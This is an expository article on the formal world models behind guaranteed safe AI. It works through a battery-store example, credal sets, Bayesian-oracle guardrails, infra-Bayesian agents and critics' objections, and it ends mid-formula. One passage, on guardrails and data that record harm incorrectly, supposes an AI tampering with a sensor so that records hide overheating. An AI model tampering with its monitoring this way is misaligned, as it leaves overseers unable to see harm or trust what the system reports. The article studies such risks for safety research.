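# Building and checking the formal world models behind provably safe AI

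## The world model and its place in a safety proof

In research on provably safe AI, a world model is a mathematical description of what would happen in the world if an AI system gave a certain output. Engineers have long used such descriptions. Before a bridge is built, for example, they use equations for load and wind to predict how it will behave. Some AI researchers want to apply the same approach to powerful AI systems. The system would propose an action, which would take effect only if a proof showed that the risk of harm, according to the world model, stays under an agreed limit.

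Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, named this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They object to safety practice that relies almost wholly on testing. Dalrymple (2024) explains the objection in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a British government research programme. An evaluator puts a finite list of questions to a model and counts the unsafe answers. Any unsafe answer shows that there is a problem, but finding none is very little evidence about questions that were not on the list. Dalrymple would prefer a bound on the risk that holds across an infinite family of starting conditions, which a proof can establish and a list of tests cannot.

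Bridges come up often in this literature. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, recalls that roughly a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Today an engineer can estimate the probability that a given bridge will collapse under a given load.

### One decision at a battery store

An AI system could, for example, control the cooling fans in a building full of lithium-ion batteries that store power for the electricity grid. The cells warm up as they charge and discharge, and a cell that gets hot enough can catch fire. The system sets the fan speed once a minute, and each minute counts as one step. The operator wants at most a 1% chance that any cell reaches 50 degrees Celsius within the next ten steps.

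That last sentence, once someone writes it in mathematics, is the safety specification: a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. With T(t) for the temperature of the hottest cell after step t, it reads

P( T(t) ≥ 50 for some t from 1 to 10 ) ≤ 0.01.

Now suppose the hottest cell is at 41 degrees and the AI proposes to run the fans at half speed for ten steps. In this invented example, the world model supplies the three facts needed to judge the proposal: charging heats the hottest cell by at most 1.2 degrees a step, fans at half speed cool it by at least 0.5 degrees a step, and the chance of a fan breakdown in any one step is at most 0.05%.

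The verifier, the component that establishes whether the proposal meets the specification relative to the model, can use the following argument. While the fans run, the temperature rises by at most 0.7 degrees a step, so after ten steps it is at most 48. The chance of a breakdown during the ten steps is at most ten times 0.05%, or 0.5%. Even if every breakdown led to overheating, the total risk would be at most 0.5%, which is within the limit. The verifier records this argument in a proof certificate, which a small trusted program can check line by line. The gatekeeper, which allows only verified actions, then passes the order to the fans.

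A minute later, with the cells still at 41 degrees, the AI proposes running the fans at quarter speed to save electricity. At that speed, the model guarantees only 0.2 degrees of cooling per step, so the upper bound becomes 41 + 10 × 1.0 = 51 degrees and the proof fails. The gatekeeper rejects the proposal, and a simpler backup controller keeps the fans running. The cells might never have passed 45 degrees at quarter speed, but the gatekeeper rejects any proposal the verifier can't prove safe, even if it hasn't been shown to be dangerous.

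The AI can do the hard part of the proving itself. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, writes in a comment under Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the complicated system may run any computation but must supply a proof with its solution, and that checking a proof is simple and takes little computation. People then need to trust the checker, the specification and the world model, but not the AI.

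Writers use the word "gatekeeper" slightly differently. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which runs Dalrymple's programme, counts the world model and the specification as parts of the gatekeeper (ARIA, 2025), while others use the word only for the gate. A more serious mistake is to confuse the world model with the AI's own picture of the world. A large neural network may well contain some internal model of its surroundings, but the world model in a safety proof is a separate object that people can inspect, and the two may differ. The host of The Cognitive Revolution admits to confusing them until about half an hour into the interview.

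### Why the proof needs a model

Some properties of an AI system can be proved without a world model. "Whenever a sensor reads above 45 degrees, the controller commands full fan speed" is a statement about inputs and outputs, so a verifier can in principle prove it from the controller's code. Adversarial robustness, the property that small changes to an input do not flip the output, is of the same kind. Such results are useful, but the code doesn't describe the battery cells, the air around them or how fires start. If the sensor is reading the wrong corner of the building or the fan has a broken belt, the batteries can catch fire even though the theorem about the code is true.

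A specification about outcomes has to refer to things outside the AI, which requires a mathematical object to represent them. Dalrymple gives this as the reason for building world models, because input-output specifications can capture a few non-trivial properties "but not any physical kind of safety".

A safety claim can depend on a world model even when its proof appears not to need one. In Omohundro's example, a DNA synthesis machine makes only sequences from an approved list. The gate in front of the machine compares each request with the list, which requires no biology. But a safety board had to use biology to decide which sequences are harmless, so the claim that the machine is safe still depends on someone's model of the world, which the proof does not check.

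### What the model has to cover

Under Definition 3.1 of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, an AI system is guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier jointly produce. The specification should reflect the risks that society is prepared to accept. The verifier must provide a checkable guarantee relative to the world model. The model must include all relevant effects of the AI's outputs and handle uncertainty about them conservatively.

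Covering "all the relevant effects" is demanding, and how demanding depends on which effects count as relevant. In an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defender of the paper argued that the model needs to predict only the variables that matter to the specification, within the range of outputs the AI may give. An engineer can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a certain size without modelling the earth's climate, and a cryptographer can prove a protocol unbreakable, given certain assumptions, without a theory of the people who use it. A sceptic in the same discussion objected that the variables that matter to safety can depend on almost anything else through chains of intermediate causes, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting the world.

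The specification for the battery store mentions only temperature, which depends primarily on heat flow: how fast the cells produce heat at a given charging rate, how it spreads to neighbouring cells, and how quickly moving air carries it away. The world model also needs to describe the fans, including how they wear and fail, and the sensors, because the AI acts on readings that may be late or wrong. It needs to include the weather because the fans blow in outside air, which cools the cells less on a hot afternoon.

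Staff can also affect the risk of fire. A technician might prop a door open or stack boxes in front of a vent. Some of what staff do is a response to the AI's outputs. If the AI runs the fans at full speed all night, someone in the next office may switch them off to stop the noise. A model that leaves out this response misses a causal path from the AI's decision to a fire, and the proof won't show the omission.

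Electricity prices are relevant because they affect when the store charges, which affects how much heat the cells produce. This is a small example of the sceptic's chain of causes. The modeller can leave price out of the model by letting the charging rate take any value up to the equipment's physical maximum and requiring the proof to hold for every such value, though this makes the bound more pessimistic. Staff behaviour is harder to leave out in this way, because "the staff may do anything" includes disconnecting every fan, and no safety proof can hold in that case.

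### Six levels of world model

The paper ranks ways of obtaining a world model from 0 to 5 by how much assurance each could support. Several levels use probabilistic causal models, which record what influences what, and with what probabilities, so they can be used to infer the effects of an intervention.

| Level | Kind of world model | What it could look like at the battery store |
|---|---|---|
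| 0 | No explicit model | Engineers try out the controller and watch what happens |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network learns from past logs to predict temperatures, in a way nobody can read |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature | The generator proposes many accounts of how heat moves, and engineers check that it gives the standard heat equations enough weight |
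| 3 | Causal models that human experts have audited in full, possibly after a machine drafted them | Battery and ventilation engineers go through every equation and every assumed failure rate |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics | A proof derives the limit on heating from the physics of the cell |
| 5 | No particular model, because the guarantee covers all possible worlds | Only facts that hold whatever the batteries do, such as theorems about the controller's code |

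Level 5 is of little use for a battery store, although it sounds like the highest standard. In some conceivable world the cells ignite whatever the fans do, so no temperature limit can hold in all conceivable worlds.

The authors disagree about which level of model is sufficient. In *The Cognitive Revolution*, Ammann rules out relying on a black box, since nobody can tell how it will behave in conditions unlike its training data, and describes three acceptable "shades" that correspond to levels 2, 3 and 4. Dalrymple requires level 3, where teams of humans audit the model, if it is to serve as the root of trust for a system's certification. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark have argued for level 4, which Ammann thinks may be feasible for hardware components such as tamper-resistant chips. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists both causal models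 and abstractions of physical law as research directions and describes them as "challenging to construct".

One model can also mix levels. The equations for heat conduction in a battery might come with a proof from physics, while the fan failure rates rest on an expert's reading of maintenance records. Ammann advises being rigorous where possible and allowing for more uncertainty elsewhere. That seems sensible, but it makes it harder to assign a level to the whole model, since the building's safety can depend on a single weak part.

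### What a proof leaves open

Engineers distinguish verification, which proves facts about the model, from validation, which gathers evidence that the model fits the real system. The calculation for half fan speed was verification. It correctly showed that if the fans remove at least 0.5 degrees a step and the other assumptions hold, the risk is at most 0.5%. Validation would test whether the fans actually remove that much, for example by measuring temperatures. If dust has clogged the filters and the true figure is 0.1, the cells could reach 52 degrees even though the certificate is valid, and rereading the proof would not reveal the problem.

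In reply to a 2024 mailing-list post, *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, the mathematician Jobst Heitzig wrote that one can only ever prove things about a formal model, and that all models are wrong to some extent. The proponents accept this premise. Ammann answers that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the real world, and that this one at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. The reply is fair, since an explicit assumption about filters is easier to test than one buried in the weights of a neural network, but the assumption may still be false.

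A good record of prediction is also not enough to validate a model for use in a safety proof. A 2026 post from the University of York on autonomous systems argues that safety assurance requires a model not only to predict accurately but also to connect uncertainty, operating assumptions and safety limits in a way that supports a justification. For example, a temperature model could be accurate to within half a degree on ordinary days and still be useless when a heatwave and a fan failure coincide.

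### True without being exact

If all models are wrong to some extent, the direction of the error matters. Ammann's example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will be less than 50, not whether it will be 31 or 48. This prediction is imprecise but can still be true, and its truth is what matters for a safety proof. In formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals with such proofs, a model is sound if every statement that follows from it is true, and complete if every true statement follows from it. A safety guarantee needs a sound model, but that model can be far from complete.

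A model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, is called a sound overapproximation. Suppose the evidence does not single out one probability distribution over what may happen, so the model allows a whole set of them, usually represented as a credal set. If the verifier shows that the chance of overheating is at most 1% under every distribution in the set, and the true distribution is in the set, then the true chance is also at most 1%. Nobody needs to know which distribution is the true one, but the guarantee depends on the set containing it, which is a matter for validation.

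Caution of this sort means refusing some safe plans, as in the quarter-speed refusal, and some such refusals are unavoidable. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers guardrails that decide whether a computer may run a given program. It calls a guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks nothing else, and proves that no algorithm can be both, for any non-trivial class of programs defined by what they do. A guardrail that blocks every dangerous program must therefore also block some harmless ones. The theorem doesn't apply to the battery store, which has only a handful of fan speeds and ten steps, so a verifier could in principle determine exactly which plans satisfy a small enough model. It would still reject some safe plans, because the model is deliberately pessimistic.

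A world model can also be too pessimistic. If it allowed for any amount of heating, the verifier could prove only that the risk is at most 100%, which is sound but useless. Such a result is called a vacuous guarantee. In the podcast, Ammann describes a toxicity model with so much uncertainty about every substance that it would rule out making anything. Ben Goldhaber, the other guest, imagines writing a world model of biology from half-remembered school lessons, and expects the guarantees from it to be very small.

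Critics and proponents disagree about whether a world model can avoid being false without becoming vacuous. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who took part in the paper's drafting workshop and was offered co-authorship, calls it "risible" to claim that overapproximations can be sound without being vacuous. Ammann's claim is narrower than the name "guaranteed safe AI" suggests. It covers domains that science already understands well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and it excludes chatbots.

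## How a model represents scientific uncertainty

How a world model represents what scientists don't know largely determines whether it can be true without being vacuous. A modeller who assigns one exact number to every unknown quantity makes the calculation easy but may be wrong, while leaving everything open makes it impossible to prove anything useful. Most of the research looks for a representation between these extremes, and the choice can change the verdict on the same proposal.

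### Chance, open choices and gaps

In April 2024 Dalrymple's programme called for a modelling language that can combine stochasticity, nondeterminism and partiality. Stochasticity is chance with stated probabilities, such as the 0.05% chance that a fan breaks down in any one step. Nondeterminism allows several possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. For example, the charging rate at the battery store could take any value up to the equipment's maximum, and the proof had to hold for every value.

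Partiality means that the model makes no prediction in some cases. For example, a formula for heat flow may stop applying once a cell has burst, and the modeller may have no replacement. The modeller can represent this gap by letting the probabilities add up to less than one. If they add up to 99.99% for a step, a cautious verifier counts the missing 0.01% as harm. Over ten such steps, this adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

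Dalrymple and colleagues use similar arithmetic for doubt about the model as a whole. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification according to the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The formula doesn't provide a way to find ε, but if ε is 0.1% and there are ten steps, this lower bound is about 99%. Doubt about the model would then use up almost all of the 1% risk that the battery operator accepts.

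### Sets of probability distributions

Scientists often know something about a probability but not its exact value. For example, maintenance records might show that a fan has between a 0.02% and 0.05% chance of breaking down per step, with no reason to prefer any figure in that range. This is Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which the evidence doesn't justify choosing a single probability distribution. A credal set represents this uncertainty by including every distribution consistent with the evidence.

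A credal set is a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members, and closed if it includes its own boundary. Being closed ensures that the set has a worst member, not just a series of ever worse ones. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For the fan, these are 0.02% and 0.05%.

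*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) traces an older interpretation, in terms of bets, to the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a ticket pays £10,000 if the fan breaks down in the next step. Someone who believes in one exact probability has one fair price for the ticket, but someone with the credal set above would buy it for up to £2, sell it for £5 or more, and do neither at prices in between. The forum post *Imprecise Probability I* compares this gap to the spread between buying and selling prices in a market.

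Dalrymple's call describes credal sets as an "elegant baseline" for combining chance with nondeterminism. It credits the underlying idea, that a property should hold for every model in a class, to the computer scientist Jeannette Wing. Traditional verification proves that a program has a property for all inputs. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) asks what "all" should cover when the program is a machine-learned model and the inputs come from the real world. The property must hold for every data distribution in a specified class. That class can't include all possible distributions, because nobody builds a model to work on arbitrary data.

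Wing also recognises that this moves the difficulty to specifying the class, which someone will probably do using the same assumptions that went into building the model. Wing suggests checking the class with separate statistical methods, or starting with a specification small enough for a person to inspect and then refining it. Dalrymple's programme applies the demand to world models and counts a system as correct if the probability of harm stays within society's limit under every model in the class.

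### The battery store under three kinds of uncertainty

A simpler model of the battery store shows the difference this makes. Each minute, the store is in one of three states: normal, hot or overheated. It starts out normal. A normal store becomes hot with probability p and otherwise stays normal. A hot store overheats with probability q and otherwise returns to normal. The specification still allows at most a 1% chance of overheating within ten steps. All the figures are invented.

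Let N(k) be the chance of overheating within the next k steps if the store is normal now, and H(k) the same chance if it is hot now. With no steps left, both are zero. For longer periods, each value follows from the values for one step fewer:

N(k) = p × H(k−1) + (1 − p) × N(k−1)

H(k) = q + (1 − q) × N(k−1)

The first line covers the two things that can happen to a normal store. It becomes hot and has k−1 steps left in which to overheat, or it stays normal and has k−1 steps left. In the second line, a hot store either overheats at once or returns to normal. Working upwards from zero gives these values:

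| Steps left | From normal (p = 0.02, q = 0.05) | From hot (p = 0.02, q = 0.05) | From normal (p = 0.03, q = 0.08) | From hot (p = 0.03, q = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5.00% | 0% | 8.00% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 5.00% | 0.24% | 8.00% |
| 3 | 0.20% | 5.10% | 0.47% | 8.22% |
| 5 | 0.39% | 5.28% | 0.94% | 8.65% |
| 10 | 0.88% | 5.74% | 2.09% | 9.71% |

If p is 0.02 and q is 0.05, the ten-step risk is 0.88% and the proof passes. But a small error in these numbers can change the result. If p is really 0.023 and q is still 0.05, the risk is 1.01%, which is over the limit.

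Now suppose the evidence shows only that p is between 0.02 and 0.03 and q is between 0.05 and 0.08. Computer scientists represent this with an interval model, which *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) defines as a model that gives each possible transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. Interval models belong to a wider family called robust Markov decision processes, which Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) survey in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The usual way to solve them is to run the same step-by-step calculation with the most harmful permitted probabilities at every step.

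The largest values of p and q are the most harmful here, because a hot store is always in more danger than a normal one and overheating is the worst outcome. They give an upper probability of overheating of 2.09%, so the proof fails. Because the calculation recomputes the worst values at each step, the bound also holds if p and q vary within their ranges from one minute to the next.

As with the quarter-speed plan, the failed proof means only that the evidence doesn't rule out values that would break the limit, not that the store is dangerous.

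A Bayesian would handle the same uncertainty by giving each possibility a weight. With 95% credence in the first model (0.02 and 0.05) and 5% in the second (0.03 and 0.08), the overall risk is 0.95 × 0.88% + 0.05 × 2.09%, or 0.94%, and the proposal passes. It would fail only if credence in the second model rose to about 10%.

The 0.94% means that if five of a hundred such stores follow the second theory, on average 0.94 of the hundred will overheat within ten steps. The fleet as a whole is within the limit, but the risk at each of those five stores is more than twice the limit. Whether the average is good enough depends on what the operator promised and to whom, and on whether the 5% can be trusted. Ignoring the 5% throws away information if it comes from long experience with similar buildings, but if an engineer made it up, the 0.94% is partly made up too.

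A model can also combine the two approaches. Suppose the engineers agree only that credence in the second theory should be between 5% and 15%. The worst case is then 0.85 × 0.88% + 0.15 × 2.09%, about 1.06%, and the proposal narrowly fails. The programme's 2026 thesis, a revision of Dalrymple's, calls for a framework that can represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty.

### Turning a Bayesian average into a bound

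Bayesian weights come from Bayes' rule, which makes a theory's posterior probability proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the observed data under that theory. If the two battery theories start out equally probable, and the store's logs are 19 times as probable under the first as under the second, their posterior probabilities are 95% and 5%. Machine-learning researchers have ways of approximating such posteriors over very large collections of theories.

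But the weighted average does not guarantee safety. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain why with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory that fits the data, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. If they vote on whether an action is harmful, the member who is right may be outvoted. Taking the most pessimistic member's estimate would be safe, since the true risk can't be higher than that, but any far-fetched theory that predicted harm could then block an action. They propose taking the most pessimistic estimate among only the theories that remain plausible.

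The simplest version of the result assumes that observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. The theories must form a list, possibly infinite, of distinct distributions that includes the true theory with a prior above zero. The posterior then converges on the true theory. To get a cautious estimate, the verifier multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, then uses the harm probability from the theory with the highest product. After enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is needed.

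Readings from a battery store aren't independent, since a cell that is hot now was probably warm a minute ago. Bengio and colleagues prove a different bound for such data. The verifier ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest probability of harm under any of the kept theories. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate is never too low, however long the system runs.

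If the two battery theories have equal priors and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The verifier keeps the second theory because its posterior probability is 5%, which is above 2.5%. The bound is then 2.09%, so the proposal fails, although it passed when judged by the average. The operator could get the proposal approved by accepting a δ of 20%. With α at 0.09, the verifier drops the second theory and the bound falls to 0.88%, but there may then be a one in five chance that the data are misleading.

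The paper also gives a weaker bound that keeps every theory. It divides the highest product of posterior and harm by δ times the prior of the true theory. With δ at 5%, the bound for the battery store is about 33%, which is valid but doesn't help the operator. Bengio and colleagues warn that this bound can be well above 100%.

One experiment tested the guardrails on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions and receives a random reward. A hidden string of ten binary digits determines the average rewards, so there are 1,024 theories, all equally probable at the start. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and ends. With α near zero, the guardrail prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α near one, it rarely rejected an action and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as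 a guardrail that used the plain average.

The theorem covers only values of α so small that the guardrail is very conservative, not the larger, more useful values. When each theory has a prior of 1 in 1,024 and δ is 5%, α has to be below about 0.00005. In a realistic problem, nobody would know the true theory's prior, so nobody could check that α was small enough.

The data can also record harm incorrectly. Suppose one theory is "the cells reach 50 degrees" and another is "the sensor records 50 degrees". While the sensor works, the two theories make identical predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the sensor fails, or the AI tampers with it, the wrong theory will fit the records better. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, both theories are very likely to stay in the plausible set until the first failure. The guardrail therefore has a chance to block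 a first attempt at tampering, if the true theory counts tampering itself as harm.

### When the true theory is missing

The most important assumption in these results is realizability, which means that the true theory is among those considered. At the battery store, suppose the actual danger is a manufacturing defect that makes a few cells heat up suddenly after 300 charging cycles, and neither theory includes it. Bayes' rule will still produce a posterior. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data it concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, by a statistical measure of distance. A theory that fits thousands of ordinary minutes can be the closest by this measure and still be badly wrong about the rare minutes in which cells catch fire.

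Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, is an attempt to reason well without this assumption. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a complete probability distribution over everything the agent may observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions, so it can be a partial description. For example, the hypothesis "Charging never heats the hottest cell by more than 1.2 degrees a step" includes every distribution in which that is true, whatever happens to the weather or the price of electricity. The agent rates each plan by its worst expected result across the distributions in the set and chooses the plan with the best rating. One of the agent's hypotheses still has to be true, but it doesn't have to describe the whole world.

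In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for very small problems. In one experiment, the agent chose repeatedly between two slot machines. In "risky" worlds, the machine that usually gave more points also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent left the probability of being in a risky world unspecified, while the Bayesian agents started with a specific probability.

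When 99% of worlds were risky, the Bayesian agent whose prior put that share at 1% had a median regret of about 610 points and a catastrophe rate of 65%. (Regret is the shortfall compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true world.) The infra-Bayesian agent's regret was 9.6 and its catastrophe rate was 4%. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well, so the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage came from not relying on a prior that happened to be very wrong. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution made it perform worse, with a median regret of 39.6 against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

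Other recent work is about whether an agent can learn efficiently from such partial hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, proved limits on regret for a broad class of problems but didn't address computation time. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, addressed computation time for a narrower class. In each round of the game they study, a learner picks an option. An adversary then picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that option, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. The learner has to do nearly as well as someone who knew the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices.

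In one case, the options and the outcomes each fill a ball, rewards are linear, and every hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. For this case, researchers found a polynomial-time algorithm whose total regret over T rounds grows roughly as the square root of T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. They had first proved a weaker bound, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to this one, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

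Small changes make the problem much harder. It becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all ways to assign probabilities to a finite list of results), so nobody knows an efficient method for solving it in general. Even a learner that already knew the true hypothesis would have trouble finding the best option.

This is less discouraging for a gatekeeper than for an agent, because the hard part is searching for the option with the best worst case. A gatekeeper only needs to find the worst case for one given option, which under linear constraints is a kind of convex problem that computers solve routinely. The AI that makes the proposals still has to search, but a bad search leads to a poor plan rather than an unsafe one.

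### Updating a set of distributions

A Bayesian learns from an observation by applying Bayes' rule. The obvious extension to a credal set is to apply the rule to every member, and some machine-learning methods do this. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) describes one such method, credal Bayesian deep learning, which combines each prior in one set with each likelihood in another.

If the set of priors is too wide, however, the modeller learns nothing from evidence. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues against philosophers who say that someone with no evidence about a claim should spread their credence over the whole range from 0 to 1. Suppose an engineer does this for "the fan is faulty" and then hears a grinding noise that is 100 times as probable if the fan is faulty as if it isn't. Priors of 0 and 1 don't move, and the priors in between still fill the whole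 range, so the set stays the same however often the fan grinds. If the engineer starts with a range from 10% to 90%, one such noise narrows it to between roughly 92% and 99.9%. To learn anything, the modeller must rule out some extreme priors, and a safety proof then depends on that choice.

Even when the set does narrow, worst-case planning can contradict itself over time. Suppose the store has either a clogged filter or a failing fan, and nobody can say how probable each is. Under either theory there is a 50% chance that an alarm will sound. If it does, the controller can slow the charging or open the vents. The damage, in thousands of pounds, would be:

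| | Clogged filter | Failing fan |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 8 | 0 |
| Alarm, slow the charging | 2 | 6 |
| Alarm, open the vents | 4 | 3 |

Before the alarm sounds, the controller compares the two plans. Slowing the charging after an alarm has an expected loss of 5 if the filter is clogged and 3 if the fan is failing, so its worst case is 5. Opening the vents has expected losses of 6 and 1.5 in the same two cases, so its worst case is 6. The controller therefore plans to slow the charging. If it drops the "no alarm" row from its calculation once the alarm sounds, the worst cases become 6 for slowing the charging and 4 for opening the vents. It then abandons its plan, even though it made that plan for this event.

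Infra-Bayesianism avoids the reversal by recording the branches that didn't happen. In Aryal and colleagues' account, each member of the set has a probability distribution, a scale factor and an offset. After the alarm, the offset for the clogged filter is 4, half of the 8 that the quiet branch would have cost, and the offset for the failing fan is 0. The controller adds these offsets to half the cost of each response and gets 5 and 6 again, so it keeps to its plan. When the set has a single member and there is no Knightian uncertainty, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

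If a controller ignores damage that has been ruled out, a plan can pass verification at the start and then rank below another plan as soon as an expected event occurs. This matters for a gatekeeper that checks a new proposal every minute.

### Joining uncertain parts together

Large models are built from smaller ones, and sets of probabilities are hard to combine because the result depends on the order in which chance events and open choices occur. Suppose a vent has two settings, one right for dry days and the other for humid days, and both kinds of day are equally probable. If a technician fixes the setting the night before, the chance that it is wrong is 50% either way. If the technician sets it in the morning after looking outside, the worst case is 100%, because the technician could choose the wrong setting every time. A model therefore has to record who knew what, and when, to give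 the right bound.

Programming-language researchers have had trouble combining probability with nondeterminism. *noDice* (2026) recounts a 2006 result by Varacca and Winskel that the standard mathematical structures for the two cannot be suitably combined. In a language that mixes them naively, three commands in a row can mean different things depending on whether the first two or the last two are grouped together. An engineer could then verify two halves of a program and get a different answer for the whole. Following earlier work, *noDice* fixes this by requiring the sets of probability distributions to be convex. *Compositional imprecise probability* (2024) uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures compose, to build another system for combining imprecise probabilities.

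Dependence between parts is a separate difficulty. Suppose two battery stores each have at most a 2.09% risk of overheating. If their failures are independent, the chance that both overheat is at most 0.04%. If one heatwave can cause both failures, that chance may be as high as 2.09%, about fifty times more. The two credal sets don't determine which figure applies, so a sound model has to use the higher one unless there is evidence of independence.

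*Capture, Propagate, and Control Distributional Uncertainty* (2023) studies sets containing all distributions within a given distance of a reference distribution. It shows that a linear system maps each such set exactly to another set of the same kind, so the calculation itself adds no uncertainty. Wu, Villanueva and Houska (2022), in *Ambiguity Tube MPC*, track sets of distributions over time for nonlinear systems as well, and Dalrymple's call mentions their "ambiguity tubes" as a possible basis for proof certificates.

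### Do proofs need complete initial conditions?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the real world is too messy for formal proofs of AI safety. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, Dickson writes, it would be very difficult to collect data about initial conditions that is accurate enough for a prover to derive strong guarantees.

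Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that complete initial conditions would be critical for a deterministic model, which has to predict exact values. A model with chance and nondeterminism only has to show that some quantity stays below a limit. In the first battery calculation, for example, the hottest cell started at 41 degrees and could rise by at most 7 degrees in ten steps. It would stay below 50 even if the sensor was off by a degree and a half, and nobody had to measure the other cells.

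But a proof does need some information about where the system starts. In the three-state model with p at 0.02 and q at 0.05, the ten-step risk is 0.88% from normal and 5.74% from hot. Without information about the starting state, the verifier must assume it is hot, and the proof fails. The proof passes if there is evidence that the chance of starting hot is at most about 2.4%. Someone has to justify that bound, but doing so doesn't require complete data.

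Dickson's objection is much stronger for systems in which small differences grow quickly. An error of 0.1 degrees that doubles with each step is more than 100 degrees after ten steps, so any valid bound becomes too wide to be useful. Ammann accepts this and excludes domains dominated by chaotic dynamics. The remaining dispute is about how many important problems fall outside those domains.

### Can a sound bound be useful?

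Zac Hatfield-Dodds's objection is that modellers can't make overapproximations both sound and informative for the systems that matter. In the battery model, it is easy to see how a bound loses its value as knowledge gets worse:

| Largest p the evidence allows | Largest q the evidence allows | Worst-case risk over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.88% |
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 2.09% |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 8.36% |
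| 1 | 1 | 100% |

Each row gives a correct bound under its assumptions, but only the first meets the operator's limit, and the last is vacuous. Which row describes a real building depends on how narrow a range the evidence supports, and that can't be determined from the mathematics of credal sets. The range may be narrow for well-studied equipment. Harmful DNA is at the other extreme. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says a proof about which DNA is harmful would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

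Dalrymple and colleagues reject the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because such an AI needs to predict only one course of events that works, while a safety proof has to cover every one that the AI's action could start. An accurate model might also exist only inside a neural network, where nobody can audit it.

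Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The simulation approximated this contact with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to win some of its matches against people. Ammann adds that this approximation has no certified error bound. The example therefore supports the claim that a simple model can be useful, but it doesn't show that a useful model can also be provably sound, which is the point in dispute.

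Hatfield-Dodds also thinks the plan to monitor the AI while it runs is inconsistent with claiming a guarantee, because monitoring would be pointless "if you believed that we had a guarantee". But the proponents' guarantee is conditional on p and q staying within their ranges, and a monitor can look for signs that they haven't. Hatfield-Dodds wants to see a demonstration project and calls the agenda "vaporware" without one. Another commenter in the same discussion thought this was unfair, because the paper was less than a year old and several projects that could test it already had funding.

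## Simplifying and combining models without losing soundness

A detailed model of the battery store could track the temperature at thousands of points inside each cell, along with the air currents around the cells, but a verifier would then have far too many cases to check. Modellers therefore leave out detail that the specification doesn't need, and they build large models by joining smaller ones, often written by different specialists. Either step can turn a true model into a false one, and much of the mathematical research behind guaranteed safe AI aims to prevent this.

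### When a coarse model can replace a fine one

Dalrymple and colleagues define a sound abstraction in a footnote. The fine model has a set X of states and a rule f, which gives the probabilities of the possible next states. The coarse model has a set A of states and its own rule g. A relation a links each fine state to the coarse states that describe it. The coarse model is a sound abstraction if

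f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g,

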